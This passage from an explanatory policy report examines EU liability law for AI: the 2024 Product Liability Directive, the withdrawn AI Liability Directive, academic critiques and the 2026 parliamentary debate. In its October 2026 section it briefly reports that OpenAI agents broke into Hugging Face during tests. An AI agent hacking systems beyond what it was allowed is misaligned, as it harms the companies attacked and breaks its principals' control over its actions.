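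Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, even if the accident happens later. A robot that reached the market in November 2026 could therefore lead to claims under the old directive until November 2036. A substantial modification may change this, because the preamble to the 2024 Directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change. This includes changes made by an update or by an AI system's continuous learning. The mower from June 2026 might therefore come under the new rules, but only if the update was a substantial modification.

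The ten-year period also restarts after a substantial modification. Article 17 extends it to 25 years for people who could not sue in time because their injury was slow to appear.

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August 2026. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Januschewsky found that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In countries that miss the deadline, claimants will depend on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

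Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, but Denmark plans to keep a separate rule for distributors. Under that rule, once the injured person has proved the damage, the defect and the causal link, the distributor must prove that it was not at fault.

### What producers object to

Producers' main objection is cost. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in its opinion on the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns that explaining technical material to judges will take time and money and could expose trade secrets. It also argues that the presumptions effectively shift the burden of proof, and that the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult,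 which came from complex healthcare cases, could apply to many AI systems.

The European Union reasons that manufacturers understand their products better than injured people do and that liability without fault divides the risk fairly. It also wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. That is still difficult, but Bird & Bird plausibly argue that claimants may need to meet only this lower standard in most cases involving complex AI.

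Article 12 gives small software companies some protection. A manufacturer that uses their software can agree with them not to reclaim compensation from them, although the injured person can still sue them. The cost of the new rules is not yet known, and the Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on their costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.

Producers also face legal uncertainty. The drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether EU law permits this. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will also have to clarify when software errors justify compensation. The directive does establish that software is a product, and Article 19 requires a public database of final judgments from higher courts. But rulings may be slow to come, because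 the study behind the Commission's 2018 evaluation found few product liability claims.

### Who is not liable and which losses are not covered

The 2024 Directive makes companies in the supply chain liable, including importers and, in some cases, the warehouses that ship goods for foreign sellers. It does not apply to people or companies that only use a product. Someone injured by a delivery robot cannot claim under the Directive from the company running the robot, unless that company also built or substantially modified the robot. As Januschewsky explains, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, but is still liable for mistakes under the ordinary rules.

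Repairers are not liable under the directive unless they substantially modify the product. Distributors are liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same applies to online marketplaces, but only if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. The directive does not require any of these companies to have insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate the victim but do not have to.

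Article 6 covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has compensated a person can take over their claim.

Pure financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination cannot support a claim on their own. A company whose smartwatch lets a stranger track a child therefore owes nothing under the directive if the child suffers no injury or recognised psychological harm. The same limit applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as payments for their users. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details must bear any resulting losses. Such a customer could not use the directive to recover the money from the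 agent's manufacturer. Both the child's family and the customer would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

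## Claims against operators and users: proof of fault, strict liability and the withdrawn directive

Producers' liability does not cover every case in which AI hurts someone, because the operator may be at fault, for example when a company buys a sound robot and then neglects it. National law governs the victim's claim against such a company, and in 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on two ways of adapting that law to AI.

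The Commission asked whether victims needed strict liability, as national laws already provide for cars and aircraft, for AI with a "specific risk profile". These are systems that could seriously harm the public, such as driverless cars, drones and delivery robots, or services that direct traffic or manage power distribution. The Commission also asked whether operators of these systems should have to buy insurance, so that victims would receive compensation even if the operator had no money.

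For all other AI, which it expected to be the large majority, the Commission asked whether to adapt the burden of proving fault and causation. The EU could ease this burden, for instance by letting courts presume some facts, or reverse it, so that the operator would have to prove it had been careful.

### The Expert Group's proposals and their critics

Both ideas appear in the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It defines the operator as the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its operation. A system may have two operators. The "frontend operator", such as the owner of a driverless car, decides to use the system, and the "backend operator", such as a company that runs the car's software, continuously defines its features and supports it. The group wanted strict liability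 to fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk.

The Expert Group would keep fault-based liability for less dangerous technology. Operators would have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. If a machine did the work of a human assistant, the operator would be liable for it as an employer is for a worker.

Victims would normally still have to prove what caused the harm, but the group proposed several exceptions:

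- If someone broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the burden of proof would shift to them.
- If logs were missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume the fact that the logs could have proved.
- If proving fault was disproportionately difficult or expensive, the defendant might have to disprove it.

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of the diagnosis but criticise these remedies. They call the definition of high risk circular, because it refers to frequent or severe harm without saying how frequent or how severe. An operator might learn only in court which kind of liability applied. They argue that only a full list of both high-risk and low-risk technologies would solve this, and that such a list would make the definition unnecessary.

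They also question the group's focus on machines that move in public places. A smart-home device can set fire to a house with guests inside, and software for trading or medical diagnosis can cause severe harm without moving.

Their main point about proof is that logs help only people who can interpret them. A company could avoid the presumption by handing over its data, leaving the victim to pay an engineer to interpret it, which few people would do for a small claim. Strict liability for operators might not simplify matters either. The victim of a driverless car crash could face the producer, the backend operator, the owner and the driver, and might end up suing the weakest of them.

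Bertolini and Episcopo instead propose that legislators name one party for each class of technology. That party would pay compensation first, take out insurance and pass on the cost through prices. Where insurers cannot calculate the risk, a compensation fund could pay regardless of fault.

The two sides are closer than this criticism suggests. Bertolini and Episcopo also favour strict liability for the party that benefits from a technology and controls its risks, but they want legislators to identify that party in advance. This would make liability more predictable, but a new kind of robot would have no special rule until legislators adopted one.

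### The cleaning robot and the stroller

In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission used a hypothetical accident to explain the problem of proof. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city, and one employee supervises them remotely. Someone parks a colourful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. A robot fails to recognise the stroller and hits it, injuring the baby. The father sees the accident and suffers psychological trauma.

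There are many possible causes. The robot's vision system may have misread the image. Its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The employee may not have been watching properly, perhaps because the control interface malfunctioned. Someone may have interfered with the robot's sensors.

To bring a fault claim against the cleaning company, the parents must identify something that the company or its employee did wrong. They saw only the collision, so they do not know whether an update was available or what the employee could see, and the robot chose its own path. If everyone was careful and the robot made a mistake, no one was at fault.

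Even if the parents discover that the company skipped an update, they must still prove that this caused the accident by showing that the updated robot would have stopped. An expert with access to the logs might rule out interference with the sensors and find that the robot did not detect the stroller and kept moving. But the robot's movement depended on several opaque systems, and the Commission thought that tracing a clear causal link from any particular input to the collision would probably be impossible.

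The parents could also sue the manufacturer without proving fault, and the 2024 Directive makes such claims easier. But if the robot was not defective and poor supervision caused the accident, they could sue only the cleaning company.

The European Commission saw no such problem where AI only advises a person. It reasoned that if a doctor acts on an AI system's wrong diagnosis, the patient can sue over the doctor's decision. This seems too optimistic, since a doctor who reasonably relied on a well-tested system may not have been careless.

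### The evidence for a problem

The Commission had no court cases to support its example and acknowledged that it could not quantify the problem. It relied on surveys, a consultation and expert estimates.

In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so cited liability, more than any other external obstacle. This is weak support for easing the burden of proof, because a company that fears having to pay damages is unlikely to welcome a law that helps victims sue it. The Commission argued that uncertainty about the rules also deters companies, but the 43% figure does not separate that uncertainty from fear of liability.

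Responses to the consultation, which ran from October 2021 to January 2022, were more mixed. Of 227 respondents, 153 agreed that it could be difficult to link damage from highly autonomous AI to a liable person. Among businesses, 38 of 85 disagreed and 30 agreed. However, 35 businesses agreed and 24 disagreed that victims could struggle to prove their case when AI is opaque and complex, and just over half of businesses agreed that this left victims less protected.

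According to the European Commission, 44 of 85 businesses disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, and 49 did not accept that the existing rules could reduce trust in AI or slow its uptake. These answers weakened the case for an EU law, which rested largely on obstacles to the internal market.

A behavioural study by the research company Kantar for the Commission found that consumers who trusted AI less and thought victims less likely to be compensated were less willing to use AI products. This is a correlation, and the perceived risk of accidents also had a significant effect, so the study cannot show how much a new liability law would increase demand.

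Deloitte's economic study estimated that the extra lawyers' fees in a case involving AI in Austria would be between about 6,500 and 58,000 euros. It also estimated that uncertain or differing liability rules affected between 1.7 and 5.0 billion euros of the EU's AI market in 2021. Both ends of that range are about 32% of the corresponding estimate for the whole market, so its width mainly reflects disagreement about the market's size. The 32% depends on judgements about how much harm AI could do in each sector.

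None of these sources could tell the Commission how many victims would go without compensation.

### Parliament's strict liability and the Commission's presumptions

The European Parliament asked for a stronger remedy than the Commission later proposed. It voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to request a regulation on claims against operators (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020).

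The European Parliament's draft (2020) included an exhaustive list of high-risk AI systems. Their operators would be strictly liable for harm to life, health, physical integrity and property, and for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. They would also need liability insurance. For all other AI, courts would presume fault unless the operator proved that it had met its duty of care.

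Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that listing only the high-risk systems would make clear to everyone which rule applied. They argue that the draft defined AI so broadly that a doctor using unlisted diagnostic software might learn only in court whether the rules for other AI covered it. Parliament added to the uncertainty by extending strict liability to systems that had not yet been assessed for the list if they caused repeated, serious incidents. It also conceded that such highly autonomous technology was still very rare.

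The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) kept fault-based liability and left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, calls the directive's rebuttable presumptions a "comparatively mild tool", which the Commission chose over fully reversing the burden of proof because it wanted to balance the needs of victims and businesses.

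The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, with safeguards for trade secrets. AGORA's summary, *AI Liability Directive*, also lists a presumption of non-compliance, under which a court would have presumed that a defendant who disobeyed a disclosure order had breached their duty of care.

Courts could also have presumed the causal link. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), victims would first have had to show that someone was at fault for breaching an obligation relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The defendant could then have rebutted the presumption, for example by proving that something else caused the damage.

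| | Parliament's 2020 draft | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Regulation, which applies directly in every member state | Directive, which member states turn into national law |
| High-risk AI | Strict liability for operators of listed systems | Fault-based liability, with a later review of strict liability |
| Insurance | Compulsory for operators of listed systems | Left to the later review |
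| Fault, for other AI | Presumed unless the operator proves it was careful | The victim must prove it |
| Causal link | The victim must prove it | Presumed if the victim proves fault and shows that a link is reasonably likely |

Under Parliament's draft, if cleaning robots were on the list, the parents in the stroller case would have had to prove only that the robot caused the injury. Otherwise, the company would have had to prove that it had been careful.

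Under the Commission's proposal, parents who proved that the company wrongly skipped an update could have asked the court to presume that this caused the collision. The company might have rebutted the presumption by showing that the updated software also missed patterned strollers. Without proof of fault, the parents could not have used the presumption. A disclosure order might have helped them find that proof, but only if the robot counted as high-risk. The proposal would therefore have helped more with causation than with fault, although fault is particularly hard to prove when a machine acts autonomously.

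### How the proposal ended

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until legislators had adopted the AI Act. Its research service published a study on 19 September 2024 that found the text too narrow. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, the study recommended that the directive also cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. It also recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for software in general, to prevent differences between countries.

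Parliament's internal market committee, by contrast, called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. It asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the file, to propose rejecting it. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* attributes this opposition to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots.

The legal affairs committee's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, also belonged to the EPP but defended the directive. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss argued that it could bring together 27 different national liability laws, but was willing to drop it if it added no value. The directive would have harmonised these laws less than his argument suggests, because it left national law to define fault.

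The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, before the internal market committee published its opinion. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Supporters of the directive blamed pressure from the technology industry, and Voss warned of a "Wild West" approach to liability. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions industry pressure, but describes the directive as having always been "on shaky ground".

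The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee then considered a legal challenge. *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the challenge could lead to a case before the EU Court of Justice. The committee voted against the challenge on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The Commission had said it might consider other approaches in future. For now, national law governs fault-based claims over AI.

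### The October 2026 debate

Incidents involving AI agents revived the issue in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of Parliament argued that the law did not fully protect people and businesses from such experiments. The question came up on 22 October in a plenary debate on global AI rules.

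Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. The 2024 Directive largely meets this demand by making developers liable for defective software.

Van Sparrentak's call for liability during testing and development is more persuasive. The 2024 Directive applies to products that have reached the market and compensates only natural persons. If an AI agent hacks a company during a test, the company therefore has to rely on national law.

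Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, made another strong argument for new rules: fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims (summarised in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The European Commission had itself noted in 2022 that the Act would give victims no right to see the records it required companies to keep.

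Parliament had also sought academic advice. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* covers a study of the withdrawal, completed in July 2025 for the legal affairs committee. Its author was the director of EURA, a European research centre on the regulation of robots and AI, a post Bertolini held in 2021. In an article from that year, Bertolini and Episcopo argue that easier proof is not enough if victims still have to pay experts and work out whom to sue, which gives supporters a reason to go beyond the withdrawn text.

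On the other side, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules, and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act aims to prevent harm, so it does not resolve Benifei's point about compensation.

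Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a better defence of the withdrawal. Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that there was "big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement. The AI Act and the 2024 Directive already covered some aspects of liability. There is also a case for waiting to see how courts apply the 2024 Directive, since there was little evidence of a wider problem in 2022. The delay would harm victims whom the 2024 Directive does not cover.

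Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would do little to help a company hacked by an AI agent during a test. The company would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. It could not use the disclosure rules unless the system was high-risk, and a general-purpose model under development usually is not. To cover such cases, legislators would have to write a law broader than the proposal the Commission withdrew.
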